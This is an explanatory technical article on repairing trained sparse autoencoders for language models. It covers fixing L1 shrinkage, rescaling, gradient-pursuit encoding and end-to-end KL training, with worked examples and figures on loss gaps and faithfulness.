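# Repairing trained sparse autoencoders so that a language model loses less when it runs on their reconstructions

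## The loss gap, and what it means to repair it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to analyze the internal state of a larger one. A language model represents each piece of text as a long vector of numbers, which are hard to interpret individually because most of them take part in many unrelated computations. The SAE rewrites this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions respond to something a person can name, such as San Francisco or Covid-19. SAEs have therefore become a core tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute.

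The rewritten vector is only an approximation. When the language model continues its computation from that vector, its predictions get worse, and the size of this loss in accuracy is a common measure of how much the dictionary leaves out. Researchers have mostly responded by designing better SAEs and training them from scratch. Repairing an existing SAE after its ordinary training takes less computation. This can be done by training the dictionary a little further on a different objective, or by adjusting the language model so that the approximation harms its predictions less. Most studies of such repairs date from 2025 and 2026. They show clear gains in prediction for little computation, but it is harder to establish whether the repaired dictionary still describes the model it was originally trained on.

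### Encoding and decoding an activation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. This vector is the activation, x. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, x has 2304 entries. An SAE turns it into a code z and back into an approximation x̂:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and c are offset vectors, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. The code is much longer than the activation. Each entry of z is a latent (often called a feature), and each latent corresponds to one column of D, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

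Training adjusts the matrices to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small across a large sample of tokens. The literature calls this the mean squared error, or MSE. SAE designs differ mainly in σ and in how they keep z sparse. The oldest choice is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Because that alone leaves too many latents active, the training loss includes a penalty on their summed sizes, the L1 norm:

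‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The coefficient λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes latent activity. The penalty also lowers the values of the latents that stay active, an effect known as shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with a TopK function, which keeps the K largest entries and zeroes the rest. L0 then equals K, and the main training loss is the squared error alone.

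In the JumpReLU design, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) presented in *Jumping Ahead*, each latent has its own learned threshold θ. An input a comes out unchanged if it exceeds θ and as zero otherwise. The penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their sizes:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

This count changes only in jumps, so it gives no ordinary gradient for adjusting a threshold. Training has to estimate that gradient from inputs near the threshold. To see how the three functions differ, suppose four latents receive the inputs 2.1, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5. ReLU keeps the first three, TopK with K = 2 keeps 2.1 and 0.8, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps only 2.1.

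None of these losses depends on what the language model goes on to do with x. Engineers can therefore run the model once, store its activations and train many SAEs on the stored copies. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk and used them to train more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. The drawback is that squared error penalizes a mistake in a direction that doesn't affect the later layers as much as an equally large mistake in a direction that the next prediction depends on.

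### Splicing in the reconstruction

Researchers measure how much the errors matter by splicing the SAE into the model. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE reads the output of layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0. Layers 0 to 12 process a passage as usual and produce an activation x for each token. The SAE encodes x and decodes it to a reconstruction x̂, which replaces x. Layers 13 to 25, with their weights unchanged, then run on the reconstructions. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the evaluator compares these probabilities with the tokens that actually come next in the passage.

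The comparison uses cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over tokens. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

loss gap = loss with the reconstruction spliced in − loss of the original model

share of the gap closed = (gap before the repair − gap after it) / gap before the repair

Lieberum and colleagues call the gap "delta LM loss". *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) defines it as the loss with the SAE minus the base loss, and reports how much each repair reduces it, in nats and as a percentage.

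The loss gap depends heavily on where the SAE is placed. The SAE in the layer 12 example reconstructs the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output and through which all earlier computation reaches later layers. A single attention or MLP block contributes only a small part of that vector, so even a poor reconstruction of one block's output changes the whole vector fairly little. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is probably why SAEs on the residual stream had consistently larger loss gaps in their results than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although the fraction of variance left unexplained was roughly the same.

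Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page on a public site that hosts SAEs and their test results, gives figures for one such residual-stream SAE. It has 16,384 latents, of which about 80 are active on a typical token, and its reconstructions explain 75 percent of the variance in the activations. The original model has a loss of 2.94 nats, which rises to 3.05 with the SAE spliced in. This gap of 0.11 nats means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token falls by about a tenth.

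Many papers report a different number, the fraction of loss recovered. It compares the SAE with the crudest possible replacement, a vector of zeros in place of x. In the formula of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the numerator is the improvement of the reconstruction over zeros, and the denominator is the improvement of the true activation over zeros. Gemma-2-2B has a loss of 12.44 nats when its layer 12 activations are zero, so the example comes to

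(12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94) = 9.39 / 9.50 ≈ 0.988

Now suppose that a repair halves the gap, bringing the loss down to 2.995. The fraction recovered rises by only 0.006, to 0.994, because nearly all of its range covers states in which the model is useless. Gao and colleagues criticize the measure for the same reason, using the example of their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2 percent of the loss by this measure, but GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicted only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

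The loss gap is the better measure for judging repairs, but the share of it that a repair closes needs careful interpretation. That share depends on the initial gap, so closing half of a large gap may reduce the loss by far more nats than closing half of a small one. Shares computed from published losses can also be imprecise. The losses in the Gemma example are rounded to two decimals, so the true gap could be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.12. Comparisons are fair only at equal L0, because an SAE allowed more latents per token will usually reconstruct better even without repair.

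### Matching the text and matching the model

Cross-entropy compares a model's predictions with the text. A repair has a somewhat different target, the predictions that the original model would have made. The usual measure of distance from that target is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(t) is the original model's probability for token t, and Q(t) is the spliced model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

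where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

A spliced model can match the original's loss and still predict differently. Suppose the next word in a passage is "river", and the original model gives probabilities of 0.5 to "river", 0.3 to "lake" and 0.2 to "road". The spliced model gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats on this token, so the loss gap is zero, but the KL divergence is about 0.04 because the probabilities of "lake" and "road" are swapped. Over a long text, the spliced model may also do worse on some tokens and better on others. These differences can cancel in the average loss, and the gap can even be negative. The KL divergence on each token is never negative, so it can't cancel in this way.

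In practice, the loss gap and the KL divergence are often close. Neuronpedia lists a KL divergence of 0.10 for the Gemma example, whose loss gap is 0.11. This is expected when the model's probabilities fit the text well, because the average loss gap would equal KL(P‖Q) if the text followed the distribution P. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ, and papers on SAEs do not always make clear which one they compute. Both are zero only when P and Q are identical, so the choice affects which errors are penalized most but not the target.

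### What can change after training

A spliced model consists of a language model and a dictionary, so a repair can act in three places. It can adjust the weights of the dictionary's encoder, decoder or both. It can freeze the dictionary and change the language model. Or it can freeze both and train a small module between them that corrects the reconstruction before it reaches the next layer.

Retraining all of a language model's weights for one SAE would take a lot of compute and leave little of the model that the researcher set out to study. Repairs to the model therefore use low-rank adapters, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to the original weight matrix W, so the layer computes Wx + ABx instead of Wx. Training changes only A and B. One of them usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect before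 training.

A low-rank adapter has far fewer trainable numbers than a full matrix because of the shapes of its two matrices. Gemma-2-2B's activations have width 2304, and a 2304 by 2304 matrix holds about 5.3 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64 has one matrix of 2304 by 64 and one of 64 by 2304, which together hold about 295,000 numbers, less than six percent as many. The rank also limits what the adapter can do, because its corrections to the output, across all inputs, lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues were able to cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

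### Three senses of faithfulness

A dictionary can have a small loss gap and still describe the model poorly. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each one, but it would explain nothing. Repairs raise a more practical concern, because training against the model's outputs rewards any change that restores the predictions, including changes that have little to do with what the original model computed. It helps to distinguish three meanings of "faithful".

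Output faithfulness is agreement in predictions. The loss gap and the KL divergence both measure it, and it is what most repairs optimize.

Path faithfulness is how closely the spliced model's activations match the original model's between the splice and the output. Two models can make the same prediction with different activations along the way. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) uses this to explain why training on KL divergence alone tends to make the reconstruction worse. He argues that several sets of activations lead to plausible outputs, and the divergence does not distinguish between them. Chen and colleagues, for example, test path faithfulness directly by running the original and spliced models on the same text and comparing the distance and angle between their activations at each later layer.

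Feature faithfulness is agreement between the latents and the features that the original model uses. Interpretability researchers want this most, but it is also the hardest to check. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) warn in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that an SAE may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the computation in the network. A latent for a regularity in the text can reduce the squared error even if no later layer uses it. They therefore trained SAEs on the KL divergence from the start, which is called end-to-end training. But a latent that reduces this divergence may still not be a feature the original model uses, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with.

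Researchers use indirect tests instead. The most common collection is SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, which adds seven tests to the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction. They ran it on more than 200 SAEs and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve scores on the other tests. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns coarse and fine latents together, did slightly worse than other designs on loss recovered but much better on tests of whether latents keep concepts separate.

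The tests themselves are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran most of them five times with different random seeds on the same SAE, a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He used the spread in scores to calculate how much two single runs must differ to exceed the noise at 95 percent confidence.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Smallest reliable difference, from Chanin |
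|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Take a classifier that has learned a false cue, such as gender when it should judge profession, zero a few latents linked to the cue, and measure how far accuracy on the real task recovers. | 0.031 with 10 latents zeroed; 0.086 with 500 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zero the latents most relevant to one class, and measure whether the classifier for that class suffers while those for other classes do not. | 0.083 with 50 latents zeroed; 0.039 with 500 |
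| Sparse probing | Train a simple classifier for a known concept on only the one or few latents that best match it, and measure its accuracy. | 0.035 with one latent; 0.012 with five |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent from examples, then measure how well the description predicts which new passages activate it. | 0.016 |
| Absorption | Measure how often the latent for a general concept, such as "starts with S", fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over the case (lower is better). | not audited |
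| RAVEL | Transfer latent values from one entity to another, say from Tokyo to Paris, and measure whether the model changes the country it gives for Paris but not the language. | 0.004 for the combined score; 0.075 for the intended change alone |
| Unlearning | Force latents linked to biology to negative values, and measure whether the model fails biology questions but still answers others. | not audited |

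SCR and TPP can favor worse SAEs, which is a more serious problem than noise. Chanin followed four SAEs through training and found that both scores fell as training went on when the tests zeroed 500 latents. On artificial data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when the test zeroed many latents. He advises against using either test to judge SAEs. His thresholds for the other tests are also lower bounds for many purposes, because they cover only the randomness of the evaluation. When he trained four similar SAE variants from three different seeds each, several of the tests, including sparse probing with one latent, picked a different winner for every seed. If a study repairs a single SAE and reports a gain of 0.03 on that test, a new random seed could produce the same difference by itself.

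## Correcting suppressed activations after training

The first methods for repairing trained SAEs appeared in early 2024. They still minimized squared error and were designed to correct shrinkage, which occurs when an L1 penalty lowers latent values.

### How the penalty lowers an activation

Suppose that one latent is active and that its decoder direction has length 1. Training with an L1 penalty normally fixes this length, because otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by making its latent values smaller and its decoder columns longer. Let a be the true strength of the feature and h the value that the SAE gives it. The loss is then

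(a − h)² + λh

Its derivative with respect to h is −2(a − h) + λ, which equals zero when

h = a − λ/2

With a penalty weight of λ = 0.2, the SAE shrinks a true activation of 1 to 0.9. The reconstruction error adds 0.01 to the loss, but the smaller activation reduces the penalty by 0.02, so the total loss is 0.01 lower than it would be with the correct value.

The shortfall doesn't depend on how strongly or how often the latent fires, so weak activations lose a larger fraction of their value. With a shortfall of 0.1, a true activation of 0.3 comes out as 0.2, a third too low, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. In a real SAE, several latents are active at once and their directions overlap, so the formula is only approximate.

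TopK SAEs avoid this bias because their main loss contains only the squared error. Once a latent is among the K largest, the loss is (a − h)², which is lowest at h = a. TopK limits the number of active latents without penalizing the size of their activations.

Gao and colleagues tested for suppressed activations by freezing a trained decoder and the set of active latents, then searching for the positive activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were higher on average than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. The search still improved both the reconstruction and the spliced-in loss for TopK, so TopK encoders also make errors, but without a consistent bias toward high or low values. Correcting the ReLU SAEs closed only part of their performance gap with TopK SAEs.

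*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports the same asymmetry. Refining the activations of an L1 SAE raised them by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91 percent of its reconstruction gap, while the average activation for TopK did not change. The 91 percent refers to reconstruction, not to a language model's predictions. Avoiding shrinkage is now a common reason for choosing TopK. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which uses SAEs to study reasoning in language models, gives this reason explicitly.

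### Rescaling a trained SAE

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, tried to undo shrinkage with a short fine-tune. They used Pythia-70m, a small open language model with six layers and activations of width 512. For each layer, they trained a ReLU SAE with 2048 latents on the residual stream, making six passes over 100 million tokens of web text. The SAEs averaged between 13 and 81 active latents per token. Their loss divides the squared error by the activation width d, which changes the predicted shortfall from λ/2 to λd/2. With their penalty of λ = 0.002, the predicted shortfall is about 0.5 for every active latent.

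As a sign of shrinkage they compared the length of each reconstruction with the length of the original activation. The average ratio was below 0.9 in every layer except the last. This measure overstates the problem somewhat, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, make clear. An SAE that misses part of an activation will return a shorter vector even if it has no bias. If the error amounts to 20 percent of the mean squared length, for example, unbiased reconstructions have a root-mean-square length of only 89 percent of the original. They therefore use a different measure, in which E stands for the average over tokens:

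γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error that a single factor can achieve. A γ of 1 means no bias, and a lower γ means shrinkage.

For the repair itself, Wright and Sharkey inserted one adjustable factor per latent between the encoder and the decoder:

x̂ = D(s ⊙ z) + c

Here s is the list of factors, and ⊙ multiplies each latent by its own factor. They then trained different parts of the SAE on the squared error without the sparsity penalty. This resembles an older statistical remedy for lasso regression, which also uses an L1 penalty. The penalty selects a few variables but underestimates their coefficients, so statisticians can refit the selected variables without it.

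Wright and Sharkey had to keep the encoder frozen. Whenever they trained any part of it, many more latents became active, because the loss no longer discouraged this. With a frozen encoder, the same latents fire on the same tokens as before, so L0 does not change. Wright and Sharkey compared three frozen-encoder versions with a control that continued the original training. The table gives the improvement averaged across the six layers.

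| Version | What they trained | Fall in squared error | Fall in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | the whole SAE, with the penalty | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scale | the factors s | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Unrotated decoder | s and the decoder offset c | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Decoder | s, c and the decoder matrix D | 8.8% | 24.1% |

These versions converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, at most a twentieth of the original training. The control shows that the gains did not come from longer training.

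Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so these shares are not directly comparable with shares of a loss gap in nats. The published averages imply a perplexity of about 40 for the original model, in which case the decoder version closed about 19 percent of the loss gap. The loss fell by 0.09 to 0.18 nats depending on the layer, but a gap of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 nats remained, several times the whole gap of the Gemma Scope SAE described earlier. These SAEs were poor by later standards, so a simple correction may have helped them more than it would help better ones.

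The results for individual layers also show that squared error and loss are only loosely connected. In layer 1, the decoder version reduced squared error by only 3 percent, but perplexity fell from 94 to 79. In layer 5, it reduced squared error by 10 percent, but perplexity fell only from 68 to 62, about half as large an improvement in nats. Even before the correction, the reconstructions in layer 6 were almost as long overall as the original activations, yet loss fell as much as in layer 1. The reconstructions hardly grew, so the gain probably came from shifting strength between latents and adjusting their directions.

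A single factor per latent also only partly corrects the bias found in the derivation, because the penalty subtracts a constant from the latent's values rather than scaling them. If values of 1 and 0.3 have shrunk to 0.9 and 0.2, a factor of 1.11 restores the first but raises the second only to 0.22.

Wright and Sharkey checked the theory against the factors that the decoder version learned in layer 5. Latents with weaker activations received larger factors, as the theory predicts, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of activation strength. But latents that fired more often also received larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79, and the theory predicts no such relationship. They also discussed regression dilution, in which noise from neighboring features pulls a latent's estimated strength towards zero even without a penalty, and expected it to affect rare latents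 most. In their view, it arises in the encoder, so repairing the decoder can't fix it, and it does not explain the unexpected correlation either.

There is a strong case that the scale version preserves feature faithfulness, because it changes neither the decoder directions nor when latents fire. Any explanation of when a latent fires therefore remains valid. The decoder version changes the directions only slightly, and their average cosine similarity with the originals was 0.983. Wright and Sharkey inferred from this kind of reasoning that rescaling should not affect interpretability, but they did not test this separately.

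### Replacing the encoder with a solver

In April 2024 Lewis Smith described a more thorough correction in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. He kept the decoder of a trained SAE, discarded the encoder, and computed a new code for each activation with an optimization algorithm. The method is called inference-time optimization because the work happens when the SAE is in use. It tries to find the code z that minimizes

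‖x − Dz‖²

with at most K active latents and no negative values. Finding the exact answer is infeasible for a large dictionary, so Smith used gradient pursuit, an approximate method that builds up the code step by step:

1. Subtract the current reconstruction from the activation to find what is still missing.
2. Compare the missing part with every decoder direction, and add the latent that matches it best.
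3. Adjust the values of all the chosen latents together to reduce the error, and set any negative value to zero.

The algorithm repeats these steps K times. Unlike an ordinary encoder, it can take into account the latents already chosen when it picks the next one.

Smith first tested the method on SAEs for the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. At equal L0, the solver generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the original encoders, and he saw similar results at other sites and in larger models. He plotted the gains as curves but didn't summarize them in a single number. The solver did very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so its results depended heavily on the learned directions.

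Gradient pursuit takes more computation per token than an encoder because it compares the activation with the dictionary at every step, whereas an encoder does so only once. For the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents and activations of width 2304, one comparison takes about 38 million multiplications. A code with 80 active latents would need 80 comparisons, or about 3 billion multiplications, not counting the adjustments in the third step. Smith gave no timings, but he chose gradient pursuit partly because it runs well on the chips that run the language model.

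He also found that a decoder from an SAE with about 100 active latents gave a better loss with only 20 active latents than a decoder trained for 20. He saw the same pattern when he simply kept the largest outputs of the original encoder. An L1 penalty strong enough to produce a very sparse code seems to damage the dictionary too, so a researcher may do better to train with a weaker penalty and make the code sparser afterwards.

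It is less clear whether the new codes describe the language model better. For the latent that Smith plotted, the solver's activations were close to the encoder's when the latent was strongly active, but barely correlated with them when it was weakly active. The solver also often chose different latents from the encoder. Smith inspected a few by hand and saw no obvious loss of interpretability, but he didn't recommend replacing the encoder directly with the solver without a more detailed study. Google DeepMind presented all the results in the update as preliminary.

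A further, theoretical objection to powerful solvers is that they might find a combination of latents that reconstructs the activation well but that the language model cannot detect. The model has to read its own features with a few simple operations, and it is unlikely to run an iterative search to find them. Smith considered this less of a danger when the dictionary comes from an SAE, since a simple encoder had already been able to use those directions.

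O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that an SAE's simple encoder is too restrictive. They prove that one linear layer followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code, even where recovery is possible in principle. On small artificial datasets with a known dictionary, optimizing the code for each input came closest to the true code. They also trained three kinds of dictionary on GPT-2 Small and had a language model describe the features. The median score was around 0.6 for both iterative sparse coding and an ordinary SAE, and 0.83 for an encoder with one hidden layer. More powerful encoding did not make the features harder to describe, although this does not establish that GPT-2 uses them.

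A better solver cannot make up for a bad dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs recover known concepts that appear in new combinations. They replaced the encoder with an iterative solver but kept the SAE's dictionary, and recovery still fell short of what the same solver achieved with the true dictionary, which was almost perfect. Their test measures concept recovery, not spliced-in loss, so it does not contradict Smith's gains. It does suggest that better codes can lower the loss even when the dictionary's directions are wrong.

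### Removing shrinkage during training

Later SAE designs made a separate correction for shrinkage largely unnecessary. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid shrinkage by dropping the L1 penalty. The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced, keeps an L1 penalty but applies it only to the part of the encoder that determines which latents are active. Another part estimates the latents' values, which the decoder uses for the reconstruction. The design adds few parameters because the two parts share their directions and have only their scales and offsets separate.

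In tests on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, Gated SAEs had γ close to 1, while ReLU SAEs showed shrinkage. Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. In a blinded comparison, human raters found the features of the two kinds of SAE about equally interpretable.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues also used this design to measure how much correcting the values achieves by itself. They froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained ReLU SAE for the one-layer model and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's value. The offset makes this repair better suited to a constant shortfall than a scale factor alone. The repair removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement in loss. Evidently the L1 penalty had also led the SAE to learn worse directions, which new values for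 the same latents could not correct. Inference-time optimization did better than this repair on the same kind of SAE, so choosing different latents also contributed to its gain.

Better reconstruction lowered the loss at a fixed L0, but the corrections that took little compute left most of the loss gap, and the solver made the SAE need more compute every time it was used. L1 shrinkage cannot explain the gaps that remain in TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. It may still matter when researchers repair older ReLU SAEs, whose SAEBench scores change more than those of other designs after fine-tuning on the model's outputs. All of these early repairs used the language model's predictions only to evaluate the result.

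## Training on the model's outputs from the start

In 2024 Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions instead of minimizing squared error at the SAE's own layer. In the middle of GPT-2 Small, their SAEs had less than half the loss gap of standard SAEs with the same number of active latents. But they took about two to three and a half times as long to train, and the slowdown can be far greater for larger models. Later repairs mostly try to get the same benefit with less computation.

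### Why squared error and output error diverge

Suppose that a reconstruction misses the activation by a small error e = x̂ − x. Squared error depends only on the length of e, but the effect on the predictions also depends on its direction. For small errors,

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

where F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the outputs are to each direction. The formula has no term proportional to e because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at e = 0, so its slope there is also zero. At this level of approximation, KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) are equal.

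In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive F for an intermediate layer as JᵀHJ. J describes how the final activation changes when the intermediate one changes, and H describes how strongly the predictions respond to that change. Usually only a few next tokens are plausible, so most of H's weight is in a few directions. They measured F in GPT-2 Small and found it far from uniform. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) adds that JᵀHJ is the exact second derivative of the divergence at e = 0, even though the layers in between are nonlinear.

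The formula also works in practice for small changes. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested it in 99 cases across 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

A made-up example with two directions illustrates what this means for an SAE. Let the outputs be 100 times as sensitive to the first direction as to the second, so F = diag(100, 1). An error of (0.1, 1) gives

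squared error = 0.1² + 1² = 1.01

KL ≈ ½ (100 × 0.1² + 1²) = 1.00

An error of (0.02, 1.02) gives

squared error = 0.02² + 1.02² ≈ 1.041

KL ≈ ½ (100 × 0.02² + 1.02²) ≈ 0.54

The second reconstruction is 3 percent worse, but its KL divergence is 46 percent lower. Training on KL divergence would therefore favor it, while training on squared error would favor the first. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula behind them is valid only for small errors.

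*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about SAEs in general terms, without computing F in its experiments. Two activations can be close together and lead to very different predictions, and some directions may have no local effect on the output. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard training therefore tends to neglect features with small activations but a strong influence on the output. The paper's Gradient SAE uses gradients to help choose the K active latents, and its reconstructions preserve the model's performance better at a given sparsity.

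### Two ways to train on the outputs

At each training step, Braun and colleagues run the original model to get its predictions y and the spliced model to get ŷ. The gradient of the KL divergence passes back through the later layers to the SAE, while the language model's weights stay frozen. Earlier work on end-to-end codebooks, a similar kind of sparse dictionary, had needed to train the language model as well. The basic loss is

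KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

where φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Nothing in this loss requires the reconstruction to resemble the original activation. Braun and colleagues were concerned that the spliced model might reach the right predictions by a different computation, for example by exploiting an operation in a later layer that the original model uses for something else. They therefore tested a variant with a third term:

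(β / (L − l)) Σ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

Here l is the layer with the SAE, L is the number of layers, and the sum runs over the layers after l. The vectors aₖ and âₖ are the activations at layer k in the original and spliced models. The variant still doesn't penalize squared error at layer l, so the SAE can leave out information that later layers don't use.

The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 Small before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. Each SAE used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, had 46,080 latents (60 times the width of the activations), and was trained on about 410 million tokens of web text. Braun and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and found a similar improvement.

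### Fewer latents for the same loss

The table compares SAEs with roughly equal loss gaps. A latent counts as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 500,000 tokens.

| Layer | Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | squared error | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | KL only | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | KL and later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
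| 6 | KL only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | KL and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | squared error | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | KL only | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | KL and later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The standard SAEs needed about twice as many active latents or more to reach the same loss. Braun and colleagues estimated that, at equal L0 between 50 and 300, both kinds of end-to-end SAE at layer 6 had less than 45 percent of the standard SAEs' loss gap. In one pair with similar L0, the gap was 0.228 nats for a standard SAE with an L0 of 42.8 and 0.099 nats for a KL-only SAE with an L0 of 39.7.

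More training would probably not have removed this advantage. Doubling the standard SAE's training data or enlarging its dictionary to 100 times the activation width made no noticeable difference to the tradeoff between L0 and loss.

The smaller number of live latents is harder to interpret. A higher learning rate also reduces this number for every kind of SAE, often with little effect on loss, and the end-to-end SAEs usually had larger gradients during training, which may have had a similar effect. Larger gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because the layer 10 SAE trained with the later-layer term had smaller gradients than the standard one and still had 8,000 fewer live latents, though its loss gap was somewhat larger.

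### Different activations behind the same output

The concern about alternative computations proved justified for KL-only training. The spliced model's activations were much further from the original ones at every later layer than with a standard SAE of similar loss. The reconstructions were also far too short, averaging 31 percent of the original length at layer 6 and 15 percent at layer 10, compared with 92 and 91 percent for standard SAEs. These averages exclude the first token of each passage.

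Braun and colleagues attribute KL-only SAEs' poor reconstruction of activations partly to layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream at each block's input. A reconstruction with the right direction but a third of the right length can therefore produce almost the same next computation. The KL loss hardly penalizes the missing length, and the L1 penalty rewards it. The missing length still matters, because later blocks add outputs of roughly normal size to a stream that is now too small. Correcting for length before comparing the activations greatly improved the match, but KL-only SAEs still matched the activations less closely than standard SAEs did.

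With the later-layer term, activations in the later layers were about as close to the original as with standard SAEs, although the new SAEs used about half as many latents. Some improvement was to be expected, since the term penalizes exactly this error. The reconstructions at the SAE's own layer remained poor, with 56 percent of the original activations' length at layer 6 and 32 percent at layer 10.

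Stronger evidence comes from comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds, because the loss does not directly control how similar their features are. Standard SAEs and SAEs trained with the later-layer term learned similar features with each seed. KL-only SAEs learned quite different features but reached similar loss. Evidently, many dictionaries can produce the same outputs, so a low KL divergence is weak evidence that any one of them contains the features the model uses.

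A reader of the forum post by Apollo Research, where three of the four authors worked, suspected that this instability might affect only the decoder. Many changes to decoder directions have almost no effect on the output, so the latents could still have fired on the same tokens in each run. The reader checked and found that those tokens also overlapped much less across runs for KL-only SAEs.

Braun and colleagues point out that the later-layer term may encourage the SAE to learn features that matter less for the output. The term's weight, β, also needs tuning. They used 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10, and didn't explore other settings in much detail.

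Braun and colleagues also consider whether optimizing the loss gap makes it a worse measure of quality. They argue that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance. This is a good reason to care about output faithfulness, but their KL-only results show that output faithfulness can improve while path faithfulness gets worse.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) independently tested the errors of these SAEs. They moved activations at layer 6 by increasing distances in the direction of the SAE's error and measured how much the predictions changed. For standard SAEs, the errors changed the predictions about as much as random vectors that varied in the same way as real activations, so training on squared error had apparently not steered the errors into harmless directions.

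The errors of end-to-end SAEs caused very little divergence up to a distance of about 50, after which the divergence rose sharply. Two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. End-to-end training therefore does seem to move errors into directions where they affect the model's output less, as in the two-direction example. The sharp rise also shows that the quadratic formula can fail badly for large errors.

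### What the dictionaries contain

A standard SAE can waste capacity on variation that barely affects the model's output. At layer 10, the activations vary most in one direction, mainly because the first token of each passage has an extremely large value there. The SAE trained with the later-layer term reproduced the component in this direction almost perfectly for the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly for the others (0.262). When Braun and colleagues replaced the component at all positions after the first with values from other passages, the KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variance.

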